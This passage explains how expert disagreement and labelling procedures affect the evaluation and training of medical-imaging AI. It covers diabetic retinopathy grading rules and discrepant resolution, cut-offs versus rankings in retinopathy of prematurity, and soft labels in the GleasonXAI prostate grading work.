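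More recent work suggests that such conventions matter a great deal. Rovai and Rovai translated four published sets of grading rules into formal logic and looked for eyes that the rules fail to classify. Under the 2017 version of the international scale, an eye with a haemorrhage but no microaneurysm fits no grade under any reading of the text. They also compared that version with the English screening rules on one dataset, assuming no macular swelling. Among the eyes for which both gave a referral decision, the decisions differed for 26.8%. Classifiers trained on labels from one set of rules tended to agree with those rules. Two panels using different rules could therefore each agree perfectly among themselves but assign different labels, and a model could match either panel.

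In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, published in 2025, two trainee specialists met weekly with a senior specialist who settled their disagreements. After eight meetings, their kappa for the international grade was 0.91. This is useful to a clinic that wants consistent grades, but the trainees may have learned the senior specialist's habits as well as how to grade better. Despite the meetings, they agreed only moderately (ICC 0.49) on how much of the retina had lost its blood supply, which was measured on a different kind of image.

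Having raters grade images again independently keeps them from persuading one another and lets researchers measure reliability, but it doesn't correct for what most raters overlook. Adjudication can find those things, but it produces only one label per image, so researchers can't calculate how repeatable the process is. They can get some of the benefits of both methods by publishing the independent grades alongside the consensus and having a second panel adjudicate part of the set. Krause and colleagues suggest comparing different panels as a next step.

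### Re-rating only where the model disagrees

Re-rating takes a lot of work, so researchers are tempted to reserve it for images where the model and the rater disagree. In *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, an English study from 2011, disagreements between the software and the clinic's grade went to arbitration.

Suppose a model and a rater each label 1,000 images for a yes-or-no concept and agree on 900, so the model's measured accuracy is 90%. If a second expert re-rates the 100 disagreements and agrees with the model on 40, correcting those 40 labels raises measured accuracy to 94%.

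The accuracy could not have fallen, because nobody rated the 900 agreements again. If the expert had sided with the rater on every disagreement, it would have stayed at 90%. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would have raised it to about 95%, a larger increase than the expert's ratings produced. Any image on which the model and the rater made the same mistake still counts as correct.

Statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution, and the US Food and Drug Administration warns against it in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). In its example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. Applying a definitive test only to the nine disagreements shows that the new test was right in eight, which raises apparent agreement to 99.5%. But applying the definitive test to all 220 patients shows that both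 tests were wrong about seven patients on whom they agreed, so the new test was right for 212, or 96.4%.

The original 90% in the image example was not the model's true accuracy either, since the rater's 40 mistakes were counted as the model's. Correcting them removes errors that lowered the measured accuracy but leaves those that raised it. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) calculates the net effect for laboratory tests and finds that the tests usually look better than they are.

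### Checking a sample of the agreements

The remedy is to re-rate a random sample of the agreements too. Suppose the expert re-rates 90 of the 900 and finds that the model and the rater were both wrong on five. That suggests about 50 shared errors among all 900. The model is then right on 850 agreements and 40 disagreements, for an accuracy of 89%, which is lower than before any re-rating. With only 90 agreements re-rated, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 83% to 92%, and a larger sample would narrow it.

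The rater is right on 850 agreements and 60 disagreements, or 91%. The rater's lead of 20 images doesn't depend on the number of shared errors, because these count against both. Re-rating only the disagreements can therefore show which of the two is more accurate, provided the expert is right, but not how accurate either is.

Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, studied 25,326 photographs from Thailand's screening programme. A panel of specialists adjudicated mainly the photographs on which the model and the local graders disagreed. The researchers then also sent the panel a random 5% of the photographs on which they agreed. The panel confirmed 96.2% of the sampled agreements on moderate or worse retinopathy and 87.5% of those on macular swelling.

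| Sensitivity | Treating agreements as correct | Adjusted for the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Model, moderate or worse retinopathy | 96.8% | 86.2% |
| Local graders, moderate or worse retinopathy | 73.4% | 61.1% |
| Model, macular swelling | 95.3% | 87.5% |
| Local graders, macular swelling | 62.0% | 49.1% |

A few shared errors lowered sensitivity so much because most eyes in a screening programme are healthy. With so few cases to find, missed cases can be a small share of all agreements and still be numerous compared with the cases found. The model's lead over the graders hardly changed, but the estimated share of eyes needing referral that it missed rose from 3% to about 14%. The adjusted figures are extrapolations from a small sample, and the paper's abstract gives only the unadjusted ones.

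The expert who re-rates the images should not see the model's answer, for the same reason that the pre-filled forms in the knee trial were a problem. The expert also should not know which images are in dispute. Mixing the disputed images with the sampled ones that had agreement hides this, so the expert doesn't search the disputed images harder than the others.

Adjudicating disagreements between human raters is less risky, because the model's answers play no part in choosing the images. Krause and colleagues did this. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a 2026 study in Liberia, also did so, with a senior specialist deciding the cases on which two optometrists disagreed. Mistakes that both optometrists made remain in the labels, but the procedure does not automatically move labels towards the model. A random check of the cases where raters agreed would still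 be worthwhile. *Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images*, a 2023 review, lists a Chinese study that re-read a random 20% of its grades for consistency, and one from Chile that used a single ophthalmologist's reading as its reference standard.

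## Retinopathy of prematurity: categories compared with rankings

In the diabetic eye study, the retina specialists resolved some of their disputes by agreeing on the cutoffs between grades. In retinopathy of prematurity, another disease of the retina, researchers attribute much of the variation between experts to disagreement about such cutoffs.

Retinopathy of prematurity affects babies born early, whose retinal blood vessels can grow abnormally. Taylor, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Monitoring Disease Progression with a Quantitative Severity Scale for Retinopathy of Prematurity*, call it a leading cause of childhood blindness worldwide. Widened veins and twisted arteries near the optic nerve are one of the main signs of severe disease. Doctors call these changes plus disease if they are marked enough, and pre-plus disease if they are milder but still abnormal.

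A diagnosis of plus disease contributes directly to the decision to treat, with a laser or with injections of drugs that block vessel growth. *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation* warns that late recognition of severe disease can allow the retina to detach. The definition of plus disease doesn't state how wide or twisted the vessels must be. Doctors traditionally decided by comparing the eye with reference images, and *Plus Disease: Why is it Important in Retinopathy of Prematurity?* (2010) adds that they often had to do so while the baby's eye was moving.

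### The same experts, classifying and comparing

Experts disagree even when they work from photographs, which remove the problem of the moving eye. In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), six experts, each with at least ten years of experience with the disease, classified 34 photographs as normal, pre-plus or plus. Their weighted kappa averaged 0.27 and ranged from 0.06 to 0.63 for individual pairs of experts.

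The experts also looked at the photographs two at a time and chose the one with more severe disease. An algorithm turned each expert's choices into a ranking. The correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.84 on average and 0.74 at the lowest.

In a companion paper with the same main title, Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues offer an explanation. They had eight experts classify the photographs, then ordered the photographs by the experts' average classification. Each expert had a consistent bias, as if they all ordered the photographs by severity in a similar way but each used their own cut-offs for pre-plus and plus.

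Such a bias can make an expert look incompetent. The experts matched the reference diagnosis, which came from three image graders and the clinical examination, on between 29% and 79% of the 34 photographs. Choosing at random among three categories would match about 33%. An expert who ranks all the eyes correctly but calls most of them one category too severe could easily match fewer than random choice would.

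On a separate set of 100 photographs, the experts matched the reference 80% to 94% of the time. The smaller set probably had more borderline cases, so neither range describes experts in general.

Differences in cut-offs don't explain all of the disagreement between experts. In Campbell and colleagues' statistical model, the photograph and the expert together accounted for 82% of the variation in one set and 66% in the other. Some of the remaining variation could come from sorting a continuous judgment into three categories, but some probably reflects real disagreement about which eye is worse.

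The gap between 0.27 and 0.84 also overstates the benefit of comparing images, because kappa falls when raters use different cut-offs, while correlation is mostly unaffected. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning-Derived Quantitative Retinopathy of Prematurity Severity Scale*, clinicians rated vessels from 1 to 9, and their agreement averaged 0.67 by weighted kappa and 0.88 by correlation. Both figures describe agreement on the same scale, so part of the gap in 2016 may come from the statistic rather than the task.

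### Ten images and two cut-offs

Suppose two experts rank ten images identically, so their rank correlation is 1. Expert A calls the four most severe images "plus", and Expert B calls only the most severe one "plus". They agree on seven images, the most severe one and the six least severe. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.29.

Cut-offs alone can therefore produce a kappa about as low as the one Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues found, although their scale had three categories.

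Suppose a concept detector ranks the ten images in the same order as both experts. Its agreement with their labels then depends only on how many images it labels "plus".

| Images the detector calls "plus" | Kappa with Expert A | Kappa with Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Top 4 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Top 6 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

The detector's AUROC is 1 against either expert in every row, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A developer could conclude from the AUROC that the detector has learned the experts' concept perfectly, or from its kappa against Expert B that it has mostly failed. A detector that calls six eyes "plus" when the doctor would call one is not much use for deciding whether to treat. But it ranks the eyes correctly, so a new cut-off would fix the problem without retraining.

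A detector can also match the categories but get the order wrong. Suppose it ranks Expert A's four "plus" images above the other six but reverses the experts' order within each group. With the right cut-off, its kappa with Expert A is 1, but its rank correlation with the experts is only 0.45. This detector would be poor at checking whether a baby's vessels are getting worse from week to week.

A majority vote still depends on the experts' cut-offs. If three experts rank images in the same order, but one calls only the top image "plus", another the top four and the third the top five, the majority label is "plus" for the top four. If the third expert is replaced by one who calls only the top two "plus", the majority label is "plus" for only the top two. Two labels change even though all the experts agree about which eyes are worse. As with the lung nodules, where researchers chose the cut-off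 after collecting five-point ratings, the image alone doesn't determine the label.

Averaging the experts' categories keeps more of the information. If experts have different cut-offs, the share of them who say "plus" falls gradually from the worst eye to the healthiest, so the average works as a severity score. Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues found that a ranking by average category correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from paired comparisons. If every expert had used the same cut-offs without error, the average could have taken only three values, and researchers could not have used it to order eyes within a category.

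### A severity score from a network trained on categories

Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues also tested a computer system that measured the vessels. Its output correlated at 0.86 with the severity ranking, which is good for an early system. But the human graders' rankings of the 100 photographs correlated with one another at 0.97, even though some of the graders were not experts.

Neural networks later replaced this kind of system. In *Automated Diagnosis of Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Brown, Campbell and colleagues (2018) tested a network for diagnosing plus disease in a study of 5,511 photographs. Taylor and colleagues then derived a continuous vascular severity score from a network built to evaluate plus disease, and used the score to follow the disease over time.

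A network that sorts images into categories outputs a probability for each one. A simple way to turn these into a score from 1 to 9 is a weighted sum:

score = 1 × P(normal) + 5 × P(pre-plus) + 9 × P(plus)

If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 5.8, slightly more severe than a typical pre-plus eye. This works as long as the network's uncertainty reflects where the eye lies between two categories. But if the photograph is blurred and the network gives each category a probability of one third, the score is 5, the same as for an eye that is certainly pre-plus. Very severe eyes also all score close to 9, because the probability of "plus" can't exceed 1. The score also depends on the cut-offs used by whoever labelled the training images, since they determine which eyes the network learns to classify as "plus".

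*Artificial Intelligence for Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2022) compared the vascular severity score with the judgments of 34 experts from the committee that maintains the disease's international classification. On 30 photographs, the experts' judgments of plus disease correlated with one another at 0.88 on average, and the score correlated at 0.90 with their average classification.

These two figures don't show that the score was better than an expert, because the average of 34 people's ratings is much less noisy than one person's. By the formulas for the reliability ceiling, a typical member of the committee would correlate with the group's average at about √0.88, or 0.94. With only 30 photographs, the 95% interval for the score's 0.90 runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.95, which is too wide to show whether the score or a typical expert agreed more closely with the group.

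### The official classification adopts a spectrum

In 2021 the same committee revised the classification, partly because of concerns about subjectivity. The *International Classification of Retinopathy of Prematurity, Third Edition* describes vessel abnormality as a continuous spectrum from normal to plus disease. However, it keeps plus disease as a category, and doctors still use that category when deciding on treatment.

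*P score* describes nine reference photographs that let doctors grade the spectrum by eye. A doctor compares the baby's vessels with the photographs and gives a score from 1 to 9. The mean score was 2.5 for images that graders most often called normal, 4.8 for those they most often called pre-plus and 7.4 for those they most often called plus. The photographs show what each score means, unlike the lung nodule scales that defined only scores 1 and 5. The scale's developers report high agreement and say the scale has made it easier to compare successive examinations. They do not yet intend it to replace the plus diagnosis in treatment decisions.

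Other researchers have added categories. In *Does field of view matter*, experts used five grades, three of them for plus disease. More grades capture more of the order of severity, but they also add cut-offs that experts may place differently. Experts gave a 0 to any image they could not assess. These zeros have to be left out of averages because they would count as healthier than normal.

*SmartPlus* (2025) still reports wide variation between experts in the categories they assign, and attributes it mainly to differing cut-offs. It describes a program that measures the vessels and outputs a continuous score. The researchers tested the program on 76 images against the consensus diagnosis of four experts. This test can show whether the scores separate the categories, but not whether the program correctly orders two eyes that are both "plus", which is the main reason for using a continuous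 score.

### Turning comparisons into scores

A ranking from paired comparisons needs a rule for combining the answers, because raters sometimes contradict themselves or one another. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each image i a score s_i and assumes that the probability of a rater choosing image i over image j as the more severe is

P(i over j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

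Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The researcher looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

Suppose raters choose image A over image B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and B over C in 7 of 10. The best-fitting differences in score are ln(8/2) = 1.39 and ln(7/3) = 0.85. A therefore scores 2.23 above C, and the model predicts that raters would choose A over C about 90% of the time, although nobody has compared A and C.

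Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues used the Elo method, which comes from chess ratings. Every image starts with the same number of points. After each comparison, the image the rater chose gains points and the other loses them, and the change is larger when the result is unexpected.

Both methods treat severity as a single quantity. Plus disease has two components, wide veins and twisted arteries, and experts may weight them differently. If so, a ranking that merges their choices is a compromise between different orders, and a detector could match that ranking well without measuring either component accurately. Researchers who want separate concepts for width and twisting would have to ask experts two questions about each pair of images.

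### What comparisons cost and what they buy

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of images, from 435 pairs among 30 images to 4,950 among 100. At ten seconds per judgment, comparing every pair of 100 images takes nearly 14 hours, while rating each image once takes 17 minutes. An efficient sorting method would need fewer than 600 comparisons, but only if the rater never made a mistake.

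Hanif, Yıldız and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Training Efficiency for Retinopathy of Prematurity Deep Learning Models*, tested whether comparisons are worth this effort as training data. Thirteen experts classified 100 photographs, and five experts made more than 4,000 comparisons among them. The 34 committee members did both tasks for another 30 photographs. The researchers trained some networks on the classifications and others on the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model for the comparisons, and tested them on 5,561 other photographs.

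With the same number of labels, networks trained on comparisons had a higher AUROC on both test sets than networks trained on categories. With the same number of images, which gave the comparison networks many more labels, they did better on the committee's 30 photographs, but the difference on the other set was not statistically significant. The advantage shrank as the training sets grew. All the training sets were tiny, with at most 24 images in the equal-image test, so the results are most relevant to rare diseases and to concepts that few experts can rate.

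Hanif and colleagues' label count also omits the time each label took. A comparison could easily take longer than a classification because the expert has to look at two images.

The best direct evidence on timing comes from outside medicine. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged how well captions described pictures. They rated ten captions from 1 to 5, then compared captions in pairs, with ten pairs for different pictures and ten for the same picture. To make the tasks comparable, the researchers converted the direct ratings into implied comparisons, leaving out ties.

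| Task | Kappa between people | Average quality gap within a pair | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ratings | 0.69 | 1.39 | 10.2 |
| Comparing captions of different pictures | 0.85 | 2.57 | 9.5 |
| Comparing captions of the same picture | 0.78 | 1.16 | 9.5 |

The gaps come from earlier ratings of the same captions, and the gap for direct ratings is an average over all possible pairs. The highest kappa cannot be fairly compared with the kappa for direct ratings, because its pairs were much easier to tell apart, as Minni and colleagues acknowledge. The pairs that shared a picture are better evidence, because their captions were closer in quality than the directly rated ones and people still agreed more about them. However, seeing one picture instead of two may have helped them agree, and ten questions are far too few to measure the benefit precisely.

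Comparisons saved little time, and half of the participants took longer to compare captions of the same picture than to rate captions directly. Minni and colleagues point out that reading takes up much of the time. They cite a study of paintings in which a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10. Medical images could resemble either case, depending on how long an expert needs to examine each image.

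The researchers also trained one model on 12,485 ratings and another on 12,485 comparisons. The two models ordered new captions almost equally well, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.811 for ratings and 0.800 for comparisons. The ordinary correlation, which also depends on the spacing of the scores, differed more, at 0.908 for ratings and 0.874 for comparisons. But the researchers generated the training comparisons from average ratings instead of asking people to make them. The result shows that a model can learn well from accurate comparisons, but it doesn't show whether people's comparisons would be as accurate.

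### A ranking has no threshold

In the Bradley–Terry model, probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. The comparisons therefore can't show whether the worst eye in a set has plus disease or whether all the eyes are healthy. The spacing between scores depends on the raters as well as the images, so it isn't a physical measurement. If more careful raters compare the same images, they choose the more severe one more consistently, and the scores spread further apart.

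Hanif and colleagues needed a cut-off to turn their comparison networks' scores, which ran from 0 to 1, into diagnoses. They used 0.5 both to separate normal eyes from abnormal ones and to separate plus disease from everything milder. These borders lie at different severities, and the comparisons provide no basis for setting either at 0.5. The choice could not affect their reported results, because they measured AUROC, which does not depend on a single cut-off.

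A clinic using such a network needs to get a cut-off from somewhere else. Experts could classify a sample of the ranked images, and the clinic could set the cut-off where half the experts say "plus", but another group might lead it to a different cut-off. Later damage to the eye would be a more independent guide, but it is hard to use because doctors treat most of the babies they believe to be in danger, and so seldom learn which eyes would have recovered without treatment.

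## Prostate tissue: training on the disagreement of pathologists

In retinopathy of prematurity, averaging the experts' categories preserved information about severity that a majority vote would have discarded. Prostate cancer researchers have used a similar idea to train networks. For each part of an image, they give the network the proportion of pathologists who chose each label, instead of a single label.

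### From glands to a grade

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by judging how far the tumour has lost the structure of normal glands. They assign Gleason patterns, which now run from 3, where the glands are still well formed, to 5, where they have mostly disappeared. A biopsy's Gleason score is the sum of its most extensive pattern and its highest one, so a tumour that is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scores 3 + 4 = 7. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) notes that the distinction between patterns 3 and 4 directly influences whether doctors treat the cancer or only monitor it.

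Most public datasets record the pattern or the score but not the features pathologists base it on. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, collected those features and used them to train a model, GleasonXAI. They worked with 1,015 images of tissue cores, small discs of tissue that laboratories mount together on one slide. The team included 54 pathologists from ten countries, 47 of whom rated features.

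Their vocabulary has three levels, with the three Gleason patterns at the top, nine features (which they call explanations) below them, and 32 more detailed descriptions (sub-explanations) at the bottom. Three pathologists independently outlined areas in each image and chose descriptions for them. The researchers could convert every description into a feature and every feature into a pattern.

### Less agreement on finer features

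The researchers counted the pixels for which at least two of the three pathologists chose the same label. They left out the empty background and counted any tissue that nobody had outlined as benign tissue. The last column of the table, added for comparison, gives the expected share if raters chose at random, with every label equally likely.

| Level | Labels, including benign | All three agree | At least two agree | At least two agree by chance |
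|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleason patterns | 4 | 61.3% | 97.5% | 62.5% |
| Features | 10 | 45.4% | 86.4% | 28% |
| Detailed descriptions | 33 | 30.0% | 67.8% | 9% |

Agreement fell partly because three people are more likely to give three different answers when they have more options. But it fell even after correction for chance. The next table gives Fleiss' kappa values from the supplement to the team's 2024 preprint. They measure agreement on whether a feature appears anywhere in an image, pooled over all the images.

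| Feature | Pattern | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Individual glands (separate and well formed) | 3 | 0.71 |
| Compressed or angular glands | 3 | 0.15 |
| Poorly formed or fused glands | 4 | 0.53 |
| Cribriform glands (sheets of cells with several holes) | 4 | 0.43 |
| Glomeruloid glands (a tuft of cells inside a gland) | 4 | 0.33 |
| Solid groups of tumour cells | 5 | 0.55 |
| Cords of cells | 5 | 0.53 |
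| Comedonecrosis (dead cells in the centre of a tumour area) | 5 | 0.35 |
| Single cells | 5 | 0.18 |

The pooled kappa was between 0.68 and 0.79 for the patterns, but below 0.2 for 20 of the 29 detailed descriptions that anyone used.

The published article gives slightly different figures from the preprint for some features. It averages kappa over the groups of pathologists who rated the same images, which yields 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed glands. It also reports 0.145 for single cells and 0.180 for compressed glands, while the preprint's table has these two values swapped. One version is presumably wrong, but agreement on both features was very low.

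Agreement on where a feature was located was even lower. For comedonecrosis, single cells, glomeruloid glands and compressed glands, between 88% and 95% of the marked pixels were marked by only one pathologist. Agreement also varied widely between groups. Over all nine features, kappa was 0.36 in one group of three pathologists and 0.86 in another, although the groups rated different images.

### The effect of showing raters a score

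Before the pathologists rated the features, between one and six people had assigned Gleason patterns to each core. The researchers showed the pathologists the resulting score, outlined the area of each pattern, and asked them to explain it. The pathologists could choose features from a different pattern if they disagreed with the outline.

A displayed score can pull raters towards the same answer, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose 60% of pathologists working alone would call a borderline area pattern 3 and 40% would call it pattern 4. Two pathologists picked at random would then agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the screen shows pattern 3 and this raises the share choosing pattern 3 to 90%, they would agree with probability 0.82, even though the tissue is no clearer.

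The outline also narrows the choice of features. A rater who accepts that an area is pattern 3 can choose only between individual and compressed glands, so the score probably raised agreement on features too. But the score doesn't help the rater choose between those two, so some of the gap between agreement on patterns and agreement on features may come from the procedure.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites kappas of 0.43 to 0.67 for Gleason grading, lower than the pooled values here. Anchoring would produce such a gap, but the images, raters and versions of kappa may also differ.

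*Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making* provides more direct evidence. Researchers showed 12 radiologists a random number and told them it was a colleague's estimate of the chance of cancer. The radiologists' first estimates correlated with that number at 0.68. But they gave those estimates before they saw the mammogram, when it was reasonable to rely on a colleague. The pathologists could see the tissue, so the score may have influenced them much less. Researchers could measure its effect by hiding it for a random share of the images.

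Using the score as a guide lets the raters concentrate on the features. But the agreement on patterns in this dataset doesn't independently confirm the original grades. If the score influenced the raters, the proportions used for training also overstate how certain unaided pathologists would be about the patterns.

### Training on one pixel rated A, A, B

Suppose two pathologists label a pixel A and one labels it B. A majority vote gives the hard label A, which assigns a probability of 1 to A and 0 to B. The soft label keeps the proportions, 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If the three pathologists had instead chosen A, B and C, there would be no majority, and the researchers would have to drop the pixel from hard-label training. A soft label would assign 1/3 to each.

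During training, the network outputs a probability for each label, and a loss function measures how far these probabilities are from the target. A common choice is cross-entropy:

loss = −(y_A ln p_A + y_B ln p_B)

Here y is the target and p is the network's output. With the hard label, the loss is −ln p_A, which keeps falling as p_A approaches 1. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when p_A is 2/3.

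| Network's probability for A | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.54 |

A network that outputs 0.90 for A is thus pushed higher by the hard label and lower by the soft one.

A network trained on hard labels can still learn to be uncertain, because similar tissue elsewhere may have a different majority label. But majority voting distorts the proportions. A feature that each rater marks only occasionally, like the faint microaneurysms in the diabetic eye example, seldom wins a majority, so hard labels make it even rarer in the training data. This is a good reason to expect soft labels to help most with features that few raters mark.

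### The comparison behind the published scores

Mittmann and colleagues used the Dice score to compare the model's most probable label with the raters' majority label. For two marked areas, the Dice score is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two areas. If the model marks 100 pixels and the raters mark 80, with 60 in common, the score is 120/180, or 0.67. When every pixel has one predicted and one reference label, the Dice score pooled over all labels equals the share of pixels where the two labels match.

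GleasonXAI predicts the nine features and benign tissue for each pixel, then adds up the probabilities of the features that belong to each pattern. It reached a Dice score of 0.713 on the patterns, compared with 0.691 for the same kind of network trained directly on patterns. Mittmann and colleagues conclude that explaining the grade in terms of features did not reduce accuracy.

This comparison does not test the effect of soft labels, because both models used them. The preprint's full results allow separate comparisons of the labels, the loss functions and the level of training. Each number is the mean Dice score of three training runs.

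| Loss function and labels | Trained on patterns, scored on patterns | Trained on features, scored on patterns | Trained on features, scored on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice-based, soft | 0.691 | 0.713 | 0.643 |
| Dice-based, hard | 0.696 | 0.643 | 0.635 |
| Cross-entropy, soft | 0.736 | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Cross-entropy, hard | 0.725 | 0.369 | 0.613 |

The best model trained directly on patterns scored 0.736, which was 0.02 higher than GleasonXAI. That loss of accuracy may well be acceptable in exchange for a grade that pathologists can check, but the results don't support the claim that there was no loss.

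Soft labels for the features also improved this score only slightly, by 0.008 with one loss function and 0.017 with the other, which is about as much as the scores varied between runs. However, predicting a minority opinion can't raise a score that is measured against the majority label. The advantage was clearer on a version of Dice that compares the predictions with the soft labels and weights all features equally, at 0.351 against 0.319 and 0.348 against 0.313.

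The largest apparent benefit by far is in the middle column, where cross-entropy with hard labels scored only 0.369. Mittmann and colleagues use this pair of models to argue that soft labels help most when labels are uncertain and some classes are rare. But the low score is hard to reconcile with the same method's 0.613 on features. A pixel with the right feature normally has the right pattern too, so about 54% of the patterns should have been right, even after allowing for the different sets of pixels. The score is also close to the 0.356 that two other methods in the preprint got in every run, apparently by giving every pixel the same label. An error in converting features to patterns seems likely, unless adding up the probabilities changed a great many answers.

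A model can also score well on patterns while making mistakes about features, because confusing two features of the same pattern doesn't lower the pattern score. GleasonXAI correctly identified only 44% of the pixels that the majority had labelled as poorly formed glands. The explanation can even contradict the grade. Suppose the model gives a pixel a probability of 0.4 for individual glands, 0.3 for cribriform glands and 0.3 for poorly formed glands. The most probable feature belongs to pattern 3, but the most probable pattern is 4, because its two features add up to 0.6.

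### How closely the model matches the raters' proportions

If soft labels work as intended, the model should give a probability of about one third to a feature that a third of pathologists would mark. The researchers tested this by measuring how much probability would have to move between labels for the model's output to match the raters' proportions. For the pixel rated A, A, B, an output of 0.90 for A gives a distance of 0.23.

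For the features, GleasonXAI's average distance was 0.433. Cross-entropy gave 0.448 with soft labels and 0.449 with hard labels, so soft labels alone made almost no difference to this distance. The preprint lists a much better 0.319 for the Dice-based loss with hard labels, but this is probably a copying error, because the neighbouring column, for a different measure, contains exactly the same mean and standard deviation. The preprint's supplement nevertheless offers an explanation for this exception.

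A distance of zero is not a realistic target, because three raters are a small sample. If two thirds of all pathologists would choose A and the rest B, a model that output exactly those proportions would still be 0.20 away, on average, from the answers of three randomly chosen pathologists. GleasonXAI's distance is larger than this, but the minimum achievable distance varies from pixel to pixel, and calculating its average would require knowing what many more pathologists would say.

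Small panels also miss minority opinions. If 20% of pathologists would call an area cribriform, a panel of three will include none of them 51% of the time. A model can recover the 20% by learning from many similar areas, but only if different people rated them. A large tissue area adds thousands of pixels to the training set but the opinions of only three pathologists. Mittmann and colleagues suggest asking more pathologists to rate each image, which would make the proportions more precise.

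The model never gave the rarest features a high probability. Comedonecrosis, glomeruloid glands and single cells always ranked second or lower in its predictions, so they would never appear on a map that shows only the most probable feature. This matters for comedonecrosis because pathologists use it to judge a patient's risk. Mittmann and colleagues point out that the model still usually identified the area as pattern 5, and that future systems could show every feature above a probability threshold.

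### Ambiguity, error and overwritten answers

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that experts often disagree persistently because the concept is ambiguous. In those cases, training on the proportion of experts who chose each label is more faithful to expert opinion than training on a vote. But the proportions can be the same whether the tissue is ambiguous, one pathologist made a slip, or the pathologists define the feature differently. Having the pathologists rate the same images again would help tell slips from differences in definition, because a slip is unlikely to recur, while a difference in definition should persist.

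Some of the disagreement in the prostate data is about boundaries. In 65% of the pixels that all three pathologists labeled differently, one chose benign tissue, and the other two usually chose different features of the same pattern. A network trained on the proportion of pathologists who chose each label learns to be uncertain near an edge. This is sensible, but its output there reflects how people draw outlines more than how they understand the features.

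The way the researchers processed the ratings could also create disagreement. Pathologists could choose several features for one area, but the researchers kept only one feature per pathologist for each pixel, so later marks replaced earlier ones. Comedonecrosis can occur inside a solid group of tumour cells, and 55% of the pixels marked as comedonecrosis were also marked as solid groups by at least one pathologist. If two pathologists saw both features but their final marks differed, the data would record a disagreement that didn't exist. Separate yes-or-no ratings for each feature would avoid this.

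Researchers in other fields have also had trouble isolating the benefit of soft labels. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes models that detect arguments with an unstated part. The model trained with soft labels found 0.706 of the implicit cases, compared with 0.608 for the model trained without them. But the two models also had different training objectives, so the researchers acknowledge that the result does not isolate the effect of keeping the disagreement.

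### The same ratings with other pathologists and another hospital

Mittmann and colleagues divided their images at random into training and test sets, so ratings by the same pathologists could appear in both. A model could then score well partly by learning their habits. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) used the same ratings but tested how well its system detected the features in images rated by groups of pathologists whose ratings were left out of training.

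They started with a large network trained on pathology images and used a sparse autoencoder to re-express its output as 2,048 features, of which about 48 are active in any small square of tissue. Then they trained the system to predict the fraction of the three pathologists who had marked each of the nine named features. This linked 69 of the 2,048 features to names. They did not evaluate compressed glands, glomeruloid glands or single cells, because two pathologists had agreed on them in too few places.

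For the other six features, the reference standard was agreement between at least two of the three pathologists.

| Feature | AUROC with unseen groups of pathologists |
|---|---|
| Cords | 0.949 |
| Solid groups | 0.943 |
| Well-formed glands | 0.921 |
| Cribriform glands | 0.899 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 0.759 |
| Comedonecrosis | 0.719 |

For the first four features, the system had clearly learned more than the habits of particular pathologists. The result for comedonecrosis is much less certain, since its AUROC ranged from 0.719 to 0.860 when the researchers repeated the training. The low score is also hard to interpret because the pathologists rarely agreed on where comedonecrosis was.

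Without retraining, the system also detected cribriform glands in biopsies from another hospital, with an AUROC of 0.849. Among patches that all contained pattern 4, where it had to tell cribriform glands from other features of that pattern, the AUROC fell to 0.789. These test images came from only 21 patients, and the 95% interval for the second figure runs from 0.629 to 0.963. An ordinary network trained on the same ratings did about as well, at 0.822 and 0.746. The concept seems to transfer to other images, but the test was too small to show how well it does so within pattern 4.

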